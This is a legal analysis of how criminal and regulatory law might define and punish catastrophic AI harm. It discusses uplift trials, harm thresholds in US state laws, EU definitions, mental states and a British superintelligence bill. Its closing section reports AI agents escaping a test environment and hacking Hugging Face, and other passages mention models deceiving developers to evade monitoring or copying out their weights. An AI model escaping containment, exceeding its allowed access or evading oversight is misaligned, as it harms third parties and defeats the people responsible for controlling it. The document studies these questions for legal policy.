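California's law partly avoids the need to measure how much a user gained from a model. Its test is whether the model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon, and an expert witness can read the model's answers and say whether a competent specialist would have given them. But good advice may be of little use to someone who can't carry it out.

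### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on this comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that carries a gene for a fluorescent protein. The researchers randomly assigned 77 volunteers to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without them. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous questions, were off.

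The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the effect of the models is very uncertain. The ratio of the first success rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about as consistent with language models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters as with them more than doubling those chances.

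The people with language models did better in other ways. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. They got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

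If a statute had defined substantial uplift as doubling a novice's chance of success, and a prosecutor had charged one of the companies under it, the study's results would neither prove the charge nor clear the company. Even the 85.5% figure, which is for any improvement at all, falls short of what most lawyers mean by proof beyond reasonable doubt.

A bigger trial could settle the matter. The researchers chose the size of their trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core sequence. If the true rate is near 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than four times as many volunteers, and each would spend eight weeks in a laboratory to test only one set of models.

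The models would also be out of date before the case reached court. The study used models from mid-2025, with a few added in its last two weeks, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Other limits make the result hard to extrapolate in either direction. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but 40% of the volunteers with language models never uploaded a photograph of their work, though doing so might have got them better advice.

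Benchmarks, the standard written tests for AI models, are quicker and cheaper than trials. The leading models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks when the trial began, but they produced no measurable gain in completing the core sequence. A statute that used benchmark scores as proof of uplift would be easy to apply, but courts might convict a company whose model had helped no one.

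An uplift test therefore suits a regulator better than a jury. A regulator can restrict a model because the evidence suggests a danger, and lift the restriction if a later uplift trial is reassuring. A criminal offence would be safer with an element that witnesses can testify to directly, such as whether the model gave complete and accurate instructions for a named type of agent.

### Whether existing crimes are enough

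A sceptic could argue that new offences are unnecessary because mass murder is already a crime, whatever the murderer uses. Under 18 U.S.C. 175, an American federal statute, anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, or attempts or conspires to do so, can be imprisoned for life. Section 2332a covers the use of weapons of mass destruction, including bombs, and allows the death penalty if someone dies. Neither section mentions software, but both apply whether or not the offender uses it. Britain already has an endangerment offence for catastrophic cyberattacks. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 provides up to life imprisonment for some unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare or national security.

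The International Criminal Court prosecutor's 2025 policy on cyber-enabled crimes takes the position that people can commit or assist the crimes in the Rome Statute by digital means. Killing civilians by sabotaging a dam is a war crime whether the attacker opens the gates by hand or uses an AI agent to do it.

Technology-neutral offences have advantages. Courts have interpreted them for years, they don't become obsolete when the technology changes, and applying them doesn't require deciding what counts as an AI system. A special use ban adds very little when a person deliberately uses AI to kill. At most it might justify a longer sentence, and many technology-neutral offences already carry life sentences.

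The objection is much weaker when the defendant is a developer. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, after asking an AI chat program about explosives. Federal prosecutors charged an alleged accomplice with supplying him ammonium nitrate, but they did not charge the chat program's provider, and existing law would have given them little basis for doing so. Another federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to distribute information on making bombs or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the distributor intends it to be used for a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one. A company with millions of customers seldom knows what any one of them is planning. The Rome Statute is narrower still, since it applies only to individuals, not companies, and normally requires an accomplice to have acted for the purpose of facilitating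 the crime.

There is a smaller gap in how the law covers preparation. Conspiracy requires at least two people, and in American law an attempt requires a substantial step towards the crime. Someone acting alone who has asked a chatbot for a protocol but bought nothing may not have taken such a step. Britain goes further and punishes any preparation for terrorism with up to life imprisonment, but the offence requires an intent to commit terrorism, which a poisoner with a private grudge may not have.

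Legislators could close part of the developer gap without mentioning AI. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. A similar offence for weapons could cover instructions in any form, whether a person or a machine wrote them. But it would require the supplier to believe that misuse was likely, so it would not cover a company that never assessed the risk.

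A ban on what users do would also fail to cover harm that no human chose. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently without anyone at the company telling them to, the act looked like ordinary hacking. But hacking laws generally require a person who intended to gain access, and there may have been no such person here. To hold someone responsible for such an attack, a legislator has to impose a duty on the people who built or ran the system.

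## Defining how much harm is catastrophic

A law against catastrophic uses of AI has to distinguish a catastrophe from an ordinary crime or accident. Drafters can set the threshold with a number, such as 50 deaths, or an adjective, such as "severe". American states have used numbers in their laws on frontier models, while treaties on environmental damage, whose drafters have struggled with the problem for fifty years, have mostly used adjectives. Drafters also have to decide whether someone becomes liable only when the harm happens or as soon as they create a risk of it.

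### Four American thresholds

California enacted the first of these laws, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53. It requires developers of the largest models to manage "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that their work on a model will materially contribute to a disaster of a stated size. The disaster must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things.

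Two other states adopted the same definition almost word for word. New York did so in the final version of its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois did so in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which its governor signed on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

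California's first attempt, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), passed both houses of the legislature, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The bill used the term "critical harm" and set a different threshold.

| | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | "Mass casualties", with no definition |
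| Money | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | At least $500 million of "damage", not limited to property; no money threshold for weapons |
| Causes that count | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control | The same kinds of weapon; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for; serious crimes by a model under limited oversight; other harms of comparable severity |
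| Causal link | The developer's work on the model will "materially contribute" to the harm | The model "caused or materially enabled" the harm |
| Must one incident cause all the harm? | Yes | No; the bill expressly covers a "series of cyberattacks" |

Legislators reached the figure of 50 people by bargaining. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people and counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Legislators widened the definition by halving the number, but narrowed it by dropping the words after "incident". New York also changed its causal test. The RAISE Act originally required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower test than California's, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes.

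Inflation also lowers the real value of a fixed monetary threshold. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million threshold for inflation every year, but the three enacted definitions do not adjust theirs. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion will buy in twenty years what about $550 million buys today, so the definitions will gradually cover smaller disasters.

None of the four makes it a crime to use AI to cause a catastrophe. The three enacted laws require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, describe their risk assessments and report dangerous incidents. If a large developer fails to do so, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois. A criminal who used a model to attack a city would break many other laws, but not these. However many people died, the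 developer would owe no penalty under these laws if it had followed its plan and reported the attack on time.

SB 1047 would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could still only have brought a civil case against the company, seeking damages and, for a violation that hurt people or property or threatened public safety, a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training.

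A legislator who copied the enacted definition into a criminal code would therefore be using it for a purpose its drafters never intended. An approximate definition is good enough for a company deciding which disasters to plan for, because no one would object if it also planned for one that would kill 45 people. At a criminal trial, however, the difference between 45 deaths and 51 might decide whether the defendant goes to prison.

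### One cyberattack under four laws

Suppose an AI agent, acting without human supervision, attacks two hospital networks in California. Investigators link the attack to 40 deaths in the first network and 20 in the second. Direct losses, such as destroyed data and ruined equipment, come to $700 million, and the hospitals lose another $600 million of business while their systems are down.

Under the three enacted laws, 60 deaths are enough if they arose from one incident. If the two intrusions were separate incidents, neither meets the threshold, because neither killed more than 50 people. The statutes don't define "incident". The intrusions sound like one incident if the agent released a single piece of malware that reached both networks within an hour, but like two if it broke into the second network three weeks later with a different technique.

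Insurance disputes have raised the same problem of how to count events. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center, who had cover of about $3.5 billion per "occurrence", claimed for two occurrences because two aircraft had hit two towers. In 2004, one jury found most of the insurers before it liable for one occurrence, and a second jury found another group liable for two. The verdicts depended largely on whether the insurer had agreed to a policy form that defined "occurrence".

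The meaning of "damage" matters when the deaths don't decide the case. The enacted laws count damage to, or loss of, "property", which includes intangible property. Destroyed patient records probably qualify. Lost business is more doubtful, because lawyers usually treat income a company never earned as economic loss rather than damage to its property. The hospitals could reply that goodwill and contracts are intangible property. All three laws also exclude a fall in the value of shares. The hospitals could argue that legislators meant to exclude only that kind of financial loss, while the developer could argue that the exclusion shows they meant to leave out market effects generally.

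Under SB 1047, a court would not have to decide whether 60 deaths are "mass casualties" or whether lost business is damage, because the bill counts a series of cyberattacks together and the direct losses alone exceed its $500 million threshold. The court would only have to find that the hospitals were critical infrastructure. If they were not, the bill's category for crimes by loosely supervised models would probably apply instead.

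| What the court finds | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| One incident | Threshold met by 60 deaths | Met by $700 million |
| Two incidents, with the money divided in the same proportion as the deaths | Not met, since the larger incident caused 40 deaths and at most $867 million of loss | Met by $700 million |
| Two incidents, with all the financial loss in the first network | Met only if lost business counts ($1.3 billion, against $700 million without it) | Met by $700 million |
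| One incident, but the evidence supports only 45 deaths | Met only if lost business counts | Met by $700 million |

The fourth possibility is realistic, because it is hard to prove that a cyberattack killed a particular patient. In September 2020 ransomware disabled the university hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to another city, where she died. German prosecutors investigated the hackers for negligent homicide but concluded that they could not prove the delay had caused her death. Statisticians might show that 60 more patients died than usual during an attack without being able to tell which 60 they were. An official deciding whether a company must file a report could accept such evidence, but a criminal court that had to count victims might not.

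The example also depends on the agent having acted alone. The cyberattack cause listed in SB 53 and its copies requires conduct without meaningful human oversight, so it would not cover the attack if a human hacker had directed every step and used a model only to write his code. SB 1047 would have covered it if the model gave him precise instructions. The enacted text's omission of such attacks is a large one for a law against catastrophic use, because the person who directs the attack is the most obvious defendant.

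Even where the enacted laws cover the attack, they do so indirectly, by defining a catastrophic risk and making harm reportable when such a risk materialises. A developer could therefore argue that a disaster that killed thousands was never a "catastrophic risk" because nobody could have foreseen it. A separate reporting duty covers any death or bodily injury from loss of control of a model, however few people are harmed, and would close part of this gap.

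### Words with sizes attached

Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over supply routes in Laos and Vietnam to lengthen the rainy season. Negotiators in Geneva responded with the Environmental Modification Convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1976. It forbids member states from manipulating natural processes for hostile purposes if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe" and destroy, damage or injure another member state.

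The negotiators defined the three adjectives in a set of understandings that they sent to the General Assembly with the draft, rather than in the text itself. "Widespread" means covering several hundred square kilometres. "Long-lasting" means lasting for months, or roughly a season. "Severe" means involving serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

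If a state seeded clouds over its neighbour and flooded 400 square kilometres of farmland for two weeks, the effects would be widespread but not long-lasting. The convention joins the words with "or", so one is enough. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the environment, so all three must apply. Some of its negotiators thought "long-term" meant at least twenty or thirty years. The Rome Statute's war crime of environmental damage uses the same phrase, so the two-week flood would not qualify.

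With the understandings, a treaty's text can stay short and general while military planners still know roughly what it covers. The understandings also state that their definitions apply only to this convention, which shows that the negotiators expected lawyers to borrow them. Drafters of an AI treaty could copy the method but would have to agree on new thresholds.

However, only two of the three adjectives were given a measurable threshold. The understanding on "severe" just substitutes two other words of degree, "serious" and "significant". An AI law would need "severe" most, because a cyberattack may not affect any particular area and a poisoning can be over in a day.

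During the negotiations, Mexico raised a different objection to the threshold, arguing that a ban on large effects would seem to permit smaller ones, such as a hostile flood that covered fifty square kilometres and soon drained away. The same objection applies to a rule against killing more than 50 people with AI, but it is weaker in criminal law, where ordinary offences such as murder still cover killings below that threshold.

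Nobody knows how well the understandings would work in a dispute, because no state has brought a complaint under the convention to the Security Council. When Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it, and lawyers doubted whether burning oil counted as manipulating a natural process.

### Ecocide and the complaint of vagueness

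Campaigners have tried to make severe environmental destruction a fifth crime under the Rome Statute. In June 2021, a panel of twelve lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation proposed defining ecocide as unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge of a substantial likelihood that they will cause "severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment".

Under the panel's definitions, damage is severe if it involves very serious adverse changes, disruption or harm to any element of the environment. It is widespread if it extends beyond a limited geographic area, crosses a border, or affects an entire ecosystem or species or a large number of people. It is long-term if it is irreversible or if natural recovery cannot undo it within a reasonable period. "Wanton" means with reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected social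 and economic benefits.

In September 2024, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute, using the panel's definition. Two-thirds of the Court's member states would have to vote for the amendment.

Critics say these terms are too vague for a statute whose judges must construe crimes strictly. Suppose a mining company's dam fails and poisons 300 kilometres of river inside one country, and biologists expect the fish to return in twelve years. The damage is probably severe. Whether it is long-term depends on whether twelve years is a "reasonable period" for a river to recover, and the definition includes no test for deciding that. The prosecution could instead argue that the damage is widespread because it affects an entire ecosystem, but it would then have to establish where that ecosystem ends. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, also objected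 that "wanton" makes a defendant's guilt depend on a cost-benefit analysis.

Defenders of the definition reply that its vocabulary is already in the Rome Statute and related treaties. "Widespread", "long-term", "severe" and "wantonly" all appear in the Court's definitions of war crimes, and its list of crimes against humanity includes "other inhumane acts of a similar character", a phrase vaguer than any in the panel's definition. Member states could also add detail in the Elements of Crimes, a document that helps the judges apply the Statute.

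The reply shows that the drafters of 1998 tolerated words of degree, so rejecting ecocide merely for using them would be inconsistent. It is weaker evidence that a defendant could know what the words mean, because by the time of the 2024 proposal the Court had convicted nobody of the war crime of environmental damage. Its judges had therefore never had to decide in a judgment how long "long-term" damage must last. The panel took words from the environmental treaties but did not adopt the 1976 thresholds, which were given in square kilometres and months.

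An AI offence that used "severe" or "catastrophic" would start in a weaker position, because those words have no treaty history in this field. The Elements of Crimes, the companion document, would be a sensible place for figures. The main text could keep "mass casualties", for example, while the Elements stated that 50 deaths are normally enough and that a court may combine attacks belonging to one plan.

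### "Systemic risk" and "serious incident" in Europe

The European Union's AI Act defines its most serious category of danger, systemic risk, in words rather than numbers. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the Union market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, roughly from the model to the many products built on it.

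This definition covers far more than catastrophe. A model that discriminated against job applicants in thousands of companies could pose a systemic risk without endangering anyone's life. A court could not convict someone of "causing systemic risk" under such a broad definition, but the breadth is tolerable here because the term triggers duties to assess and reduce risks. A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 also gives providers a starting point by naming four risks they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

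The Act uses a different term, "serious incident", for harm that has already happened, and sets a very low threshold for it. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one death, serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The first death in the hospital example would be enough, whereas California's general threshold would require 51 deaths.

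The definition requires harm, so it excludes near misses, which a law on catastrophe most needs to cover. If a model copied itself to outside servers and engineers deleted the copies before they hurt anyone, the provider would have no serious incident to report. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any reported deaths or injuries, so a lawyer would have to argue that such an event damaged property to bring it within the definition. The infrastructure clause has a similar weakness because it covers only "irreversible" disruption. It would exclude an attack that shut down a region's power for a week if the power was then restored.

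The Act also uses the term "serious incident" inconsistently. Article 3(49) defines it as an incident involving an "AI system", but Article 55 uses it to set reporting duties for providers of general-purpose models, which become systems only when someone builds them into a product. The code of practice partly fixes this, but only for providers who choose to sign it. They agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company.

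American drafters handled near misses somewhat better. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require a report when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring or controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. This requirement doesn't cover deception during a test designed to provoke it. For stolen model weights, though, all three require a report only if the theft results in death or injury.

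### Punishing the harm or the risk

A result offence requires the harm to occur. Murder is one, and so is ecocide in Belgium's new criminal code, which requires serious, widespread and long-term damage. The advantage is that nobody has to speculate about what harm might have occurred, though the prosecution must still prove that the defendant caused the actual harm.

A law that applies only after a catastrophe has happened loses much of its purpose. If a laboratory releases an engineered virus that kills millions of people, imprisoning the director will not stop the pandemic, and he may not have expected to live to face trial. An AI system that permanently escapes human control may leave no courts able to try anyone. When the harm is irreversible, legislators and companies also lose the usual chance to learn from the first case and prevent a second.

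Endangerment offences let a court act before the harm occurs. The panel's version of ecocide is one, because a defendant who knew that severe damage was substantially likely is guilty even if the damage never happened. Britain's offence for catastrophic cyberattacks, section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act, also covers risk as well as actual damage. A person who recklessly created a significant risk of serious loss of life by attacking a hospital network could receive a life sentence even if every patient survived. The section sets no minimum number of victims, so a jury would decide what counts as serious.

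The drawback of defining the offence by risk is that prosecutors must prove how likely the harm was. One defendant might release a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, while another launches a cyberattack with a 50% chance of killing 60. Multiplying probability by deaths gives an expected toll of 10,000 for the release and 30 for the cyberattack. Yet a law that requires a "substantial likelihood" of mass death would cover the cyberattack and probably not the release. "Material risk", the phrase in the American laws, could cover both, because a small chance of an enormous loss may well be material.

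Judges have long combined probability and severity in civil cases. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A drafter could express the same idea by requiring a risk that is "serious having regard to both the likelihood and the scale of the harm". The phrase would cover the release, but the prosecution would still need evidence that the chance was 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10 million.

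Criminal courts have less evidence about the probability of an AI catastrophe than about the risks they usually consider. Jurors know from experience that driving on the wrong side of a motorway is dangerous, and researchers have records of many thousands of crashes. There is no such record of pandemics started with the help of AI models. Suppose a statute sets the threshold at a 1% chance of catastrophe, and three experts estimate the risk at 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The jury would have to be sure, beyond reasonable doubt, that the true figure was at least 1%. If honest experts disagree that much, it should acquit. A safe outcome would not show that the low estimate was right either, since a release with a 5% chance of catastrophe ends safely nineteen times out of twenty.

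Legislators can avoid the problem by forbidding conduct that is usually dangerous, as they do with drink-driving limits. German law combines the two approaches. Under section 316 of the criminal code, driving while unfit through drink carries up to one year in prison, whether or not it endangers anyone. Section 315c raises the maximum to five years if the driver endangers someone's life, health or valuable property.

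An AI equivalent of section 316 might make it an offence to release a frontier model without first testing whether it can help make biological weapons. A prosecutor could prove this from the company's files, without an expert estimate of the probability of a pandemic. The offence would also apply to a company whose untested model proved harmless, which is a reason to keep the penalty well below the one for knowingly creating a serious risk of mass death.

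## Intention, recklessness and lawful exceptions

Three people might each release the same AI model, which can help design a deadly virus, for different reasons. The first wants a pandemic. The second knows the model might help someone start one but releases it anyway to beat a competitor. The third has never considered the possibility. The danger is the same in each case, but most legal systems would treat the three people very differently. A law against catastrophic use has to specify which of them has committed a crime. It also has to deal with companies, where no single employee may know all the relevant facts, and with AI agents that cause harm nobody intended.

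### Intention and knowledge in the Rome Statute

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the prosecution must prove both intent and knowledge for crimes before the International Criminal Court, unless another provision sets a different requirement. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". The second alternative covers a man who bombs an airliner to claim the insurance on its cargo, knowing that the passengers will die even if he does not want them to.

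When the Court's appeal judges upheld the conviction of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga in 2014, they read "will occur" as requiring virtual certainty. A cult that deliberately released an AI-designed virus would meet that test, but a company that released a model with a 10% or even a 50% chance of starting a pandemic would not.

Certainty is harder to judge when an AI agent's behaviour varies from one run to the next. Suppose an army uses an agent to attack enemy computer networks, and in rehearsals the agent hits a hospital network in 5% of attacks. Before any single attack, the commander knows of only a small risk. Over 100 independent attacks, the chance that the agent hits at least one hospital is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, so he is practically certain that some hospital will suffer, though he can't say which.

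The Court has not had to decide whether that kind of knowledge is enough. In the ICCBA's *Position Paper* of May 2025, lawyers from the Court's bar association asked the prosecutor to explain how "ordinary course of events" applies to AI tools that act consistently with their design or training but remain partly unpredictable. They also asked about Article 28, which makes a military commander liable if he should have known that his forces were committing crimes and failed to act. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than knowledge, but Article 28 applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, which software cannot do.

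### Recklessness and negligence in national law

National criminal laws often punish people who merely took a risk. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances he knows of, to take that risk. The defendants were boys of 11 and 12 who had lit newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to go out, but it caused about £1 million of damage. The Lords quashed the convictions because the trial judge had told the jury to ask whether an ordinary adult would have seen the risk, rather than whether the boys did. The American Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, similarly requires conscious disregard of a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk.

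A negligent person fails to notice a risk he should have noticed. Criminal law rarely punishes negligence severely, but in England manslaughter by gross negligence carries up to life imprisonment. Even this offence may not cover someone who never looked for the danger. In 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of Honey Rose, an optometrist who had not properly examined the back of a boy's eyes and so missed the condition that killed him five months later. A proper examination would have revealed a serious and obvious risk of death, but the judges held that the jury should have considered only what Rose knew at the time.

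A developer that skipped its tests for biological capabilities could make the same argument. An AI offence based on negligence should therefore require the court to consider what proper testing would have shown. American courts partly address this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the defendant already believed that the fact he avoided confirming was highly probable.

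The table applies the three standards to four cases and leaves aside the other elements of each crime.

| Conduct | Intent and knowledge under Article 30 | Recklessness | Gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cult uses a model to design and release a virus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company's testers warn that a model could help a novice make a virus; the company releases it and a customer makes one | Only if the result was virtually certain | Yes, if taking the risk was unreasonable | Yes |
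| A company tests carelessly and misses the danger | No | No | Probably |
| A company tests carefully, but its agents escape and shut down a power grid | No | Probably not | No |

Recklessness is probably the right minimum mental state for an offence that can carry decades in prison. It covers the company in the second row, which campaigners for red lines worry about most. Prosecutors can also often use emails and test reports to prove what managers knew.

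### "Reckless disregard" in the British bill

ControlAI's May draft of the British superintelligence bill sets a lower standard but keeps the word "reckless". Section 7 creates two versions of the development offence. A person commits the intentional version by engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system or facilitate its development. Because work to improve a listed capability counts as facilitation, an engineer who trains a model to break into computers could be guilty even if she hopes nobody ever builds a superintelligence. She cannot defend herself by showing that she intended any kind of benefit, followed a voluntary code of practice, or did the work as an adjunct to other research.

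The other version requires "reckless disregard" of the risk of developing such a system or facilitating its development. Under section 8, there must have been a substantial risk, and the person must have either failed to give it due consideration or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

A developer who never thought about the risk can therefore be guilty, which makes this partly an offence of negligence. The bill's test resembles the rule that the House of Lords abandoned in *R v G*, which compared even a child with an ordinary adult. The bill is fairer in that it compares the defendant with someone who has the same knowledge, so a start-up with four engineers would not have to show the foresight of OpenAI.

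Section 9 makes it an offence to "intentionally engage in" deploying or operating a superintelligent system. It does not cover reckless conduct or specify whether the operator must know that the system is superintelligent. English courts normally presume that Parliament meant to require guilty knowledge, so a hospital that used such a model without suspecting that it was superintelligent would probably not commit the offence.

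### A company that repairs hospital software

Under section 8(2), the court presumes a substantial risk if the defendant's activities "have resulted in, or are materially connected with," a material improvement in a listed capability. Suppose a company trains a model to find and repair faults in hospital software. Hacking also consists largely of finding faults, so the model gets better at breaking into computers, although nobody at the company wanted that. If an expert would call the improvement meaningful, the court presumes that the company created a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping others to develop it. The prosecution then has to prove only that a reasonable company would have behaved differently.

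The prosecution may not have to prove much. The precautions that the Home Secretary prescribes must include ways to manage skills that carry over into the listed capabilities. If the company failed to take a prescribed precaution and the failure was materially connected to the risk, that establishes reckless disregard unless there is evidence to the contrary. The company could point to extra precautions, but the court may not give it credit for those that manage the dangers of a superintelligence rather than prevent one, so running the model in a sealed computer room would presumably not count.

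The words "materially connected with" extend the presumption further, perhaps to a university group whose published method the company used. Most new general-purpose models are better at finding software faults than the ones they replace, so the presumption would apply to nearly everyone in Britain who develops them. This is hard to reconcile with what ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, has said about the campaign. California Insider quotes him as saying that lawmakers can restrict the precursors of superintelligence "while leaving untouched many benign specialised AI applications", which would seem to include software repair for hospitals.

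Neither ControlAI's introduction to the draft nor the sponsor's article explains the presumption, but a reason for it may follow from the case for the ban. In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published by PoliticsHome, Alex Sobel argues that nobody will control a superintelligence once it exists, and that companies are racing recklessly to build one. If he is right, the law has to apply while there is only a risk, and the presumption means prosecutors don't have to prove how large that risk was.

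The objection from legality is that a developer cannot know at the start of a project whether the presumption will apply, because that depends on how well the training goes and on what an expert later considers meaningful. Two companies could take the same steps in January, and by June only the more successful one would face the presumption. ControlAI could reply that the presumption establishes only that a risk existed, that the company must also have acted unreasonably, and that the Home Secretary will have published the precautions in advance. This reply works reasonably well for a company that ignored those precautions, but less well for one that followed them, because the draft never says that compliance is a defence.

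The presumption may also be impossible to rebut. The rule on prescribed precautions applies "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but section 8(2) does not include those words. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a customs law that presumed a man was a smuggler because he had carried a trunk containing cannabis through the airport. It did so partly because French judges had still considered whether he had an excuse. The Court said that states must keep presumptions within reasonable limits and protect the rights of the defence. Two short amendments would meet most of the objection. One would let the defendant disprove the risk, and the other would make compliance with the prescribed precautions a defence.

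### Engineers, managers and the company

Section 22 treats an individual as having committed the offence if he is "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, or takes part in activities that contribute to it. Prosecutors could therefore charge the Leeds company's directors, its engineers and perhaps the contractor who prepared its training data. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment for an individual and, for the company, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. On conviction, the court must also order that the relevant models be forfeited and, normally, destroyed.

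Individuals have a defence if they show that they did not intend to take part in activities that "would or might" amount to an offence or contribute to one, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer who had read an internal memo about the model's growing skill at hacking would fail the second condition, even if she had argued hard for stopping the project. Her best protection would be to report the project, because the bill promises immunity to whistle-blowers who act in good faith. English courts might also ease her burden, as they have with other defences, by reading "show" as requiring her only to produce some evidence, which the prosecution must then disprove.

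The American bill distinguishes more sharply between ranks. Individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard. HK01 reports that employees without decision-making power would instead face a ten-year ban from the industry, while a company could lose its right to operate, forfeit its assets and be dissolved. Several employees of leading AI companies still endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The British draft leaves differences of rank to the judge at sentencing, which is a poor substitute because a junior engineer needs to know beforehand whether doing her job is a crime.

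### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their cybersecurity safeguards and confined them to a test environment meant to keep them off the open internet. On 9 July the models got out, and two days later they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026). METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

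Nobody at OpenAI directly told the agents to break into Hugging Face. The developers had not anticipated an escape, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own five days later. But OpenAI knew beforehand that it was testing the models for hacking ability and had weakened their safeguards against hacking.

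Hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Mondaq suggests that a company might be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(B), which mentions recklessness, if it disables safeguards while leaving a model connected to an outside network. But recklessness there relates to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Britain's Computer Misuse Act similarly requires the offender to know that the act is unauthorised.

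A broader offence of reckless endangerment would depend on whether anyone at OpenAI was aware of a risk that the models would escape and took it unreasonably. Isolating the models in a test environment suggests that OpenAI saw a danger in letting them reach the internet, but it was also a precaution, which makes the decision to go ahead look more reasonable. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that a criminal case was unlikely to succeed because the company would have to be at least reckless. He described recklessness as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur, which is closer to what the Model Penal Code calls knowledge. A prosecution would be somewhat easier under the Code's definition of recklessness, though still difficult if the developers had not foreseen an escape.

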